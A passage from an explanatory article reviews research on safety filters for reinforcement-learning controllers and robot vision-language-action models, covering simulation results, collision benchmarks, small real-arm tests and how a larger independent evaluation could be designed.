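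In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues tested filters on two small simulated problems, balancing a pendulum and steadying a drone that could move only in a vertical plane. They trained each of five learning algorithms ten times. Controllers that learned under a filter never broke the limits, and they learned as quickly as the unfiltered ones or faster. The unfiltered controllers were still breaking the limits after their performance had levelled off. One likely reason for the faster learning is that a filter removes bad commands, leaving the controller fewer to try.

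Filters worked better on average when they replaced an unsafe command with a random safe one than when they chose the nearest safe one, as barrier filters usually do. The nearest safe command lies at the edge of what the filter permits, so the robot has little room to manoeuvre at the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, hardly any safe commands may remain.

Both kinds of filter worked best when the controller lost some reward each time the filter intervened. Controllers trained this way scored higher than the average unfiltered controller and relied on the filter least. The penalty encourages the controller to learn where the limits are. Without it, a controller might learn to drive at a wall because the filter always stops it, which would be dangerous if the filter's sensors failed.

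So in these two problems, training under a filter did not reduce reward. But both were very simple. The pendulum's state has two numbers and the drone's has six, whereas a vision-language-action model works from camera images. Google's four-legged robot learned under a similar penalty on real hardware. *ShieldVLA* is more relevant here because it trained a vision-language-action model. It outperformed SafeVLA, but its learned estimate of the safe set doesn't provide the hard limits that Krasowski and colleagues used.

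Developers can also skip the filter and train a model only on safe examples. In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 19,664 collision-free demonstrations in simulation and trained eight models on them. Their benchmark, which is separate from SafeLIBERO, ends a run at any safety violation and includes tasks in which the arm must avoid simulated human hands holding objects. On the hardest of these tasks, with unfamiliar objects and hand positions, π0.5 succeeded in 51.3% of runs and collided in 10.0%. A version trained on a tenth as many demonstrations succeeded in 48.9% and collided in 12.7%, so the extra data helped only a little.

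The fully trained π0.5 failed without a collision in nearly 39% of the runs on those hardest tasks. Across the benchmark, Cui and colleagues found that models often halted, wavered until time ran out, or reached for the wrong object. Filters are therefore not the only source of excessive caution. The tasks were mostly feasible, since a conventional motion planner with exact knowledge of the scene completed 87.0% of the same runs and never collided.

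A direct test would use the same vision-language-action model and filter to compare adding the filter after training with training the model under it. None of the four groups ran this test, but their suggestions for future work involve training the model to account for the filter. *VLSA* proposes training on more examples from the unfamiliar positions that its filter pushes the arm into. Agarwal proposes feeding the filter's corrections back to the model.

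### From simulated obstacles to people

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulation, and the real-world tests were small. VLSA's team ran its filter on a real arm but published videos rather than failure counts. Wilkinson and colleagues tested an arm that had to put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball repeatedly got in its way. The arm completed the task twice without the filter registering a breach, which shows that the system can work but not how often it fails.

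Agarwal counted contacts between a small real arm, the SO-101, and an obstacle that somebody moved by hand. The arm touched the obstacle in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it. It completed the task in 13 runs without the filter and 11 with it. Chance alone would produce a difference in contacts that large only about 1% of the time. But with so few runs, the true contact rate with the filter could plausibly be anywhere between 4% and 46%.

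The obstacles were also easier to avoid than people are. Most scenes had a single designated obstacle, usually a rigid household object. Agarwal's simulated obstacles moved at 5 cm/s, while the factory methods described earlier allow for a hand moving at 2 m/s. Agarwal's filter updates the obstacle's position every quarter of a second, during which the simulated obstacle moves just over 1 cm but a hand could move 50 cm. In Agarwal's own tests, misplacing a still obstacle by 5 cm removed more than a quarter of the filter's benefit.

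All four groups also used the same model and versions of the same benchmark, and each tested its own filter. The reruns of VLSA reduce the worry that groups favoured their own filters, but they can't show how the filters would perform with another model or in a real kitchen.

An independent laboratory could settle much of this by testing real robot arms while people walk past and reach across the workspace. It should publish its rules before the first run, including what counts as a collision, when a task has failed and how many runs it will do, so that nobody can decide afterwards that an awkward contact didn't count. The unfiltered runs would need a padded dummy arm in place of a person, because the comparison requires letting some collisions happen.

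The laboratory would need about 1,500 runs with the filter and 1,500 without it to have a good chance of detecting a drop in success from 60% to 55%. At two minutes a run, that is 100 hours of robot time. Showing with 95% confidence that the filtered arm touches a person in fewer than one run in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without contact, or another 100 hours.
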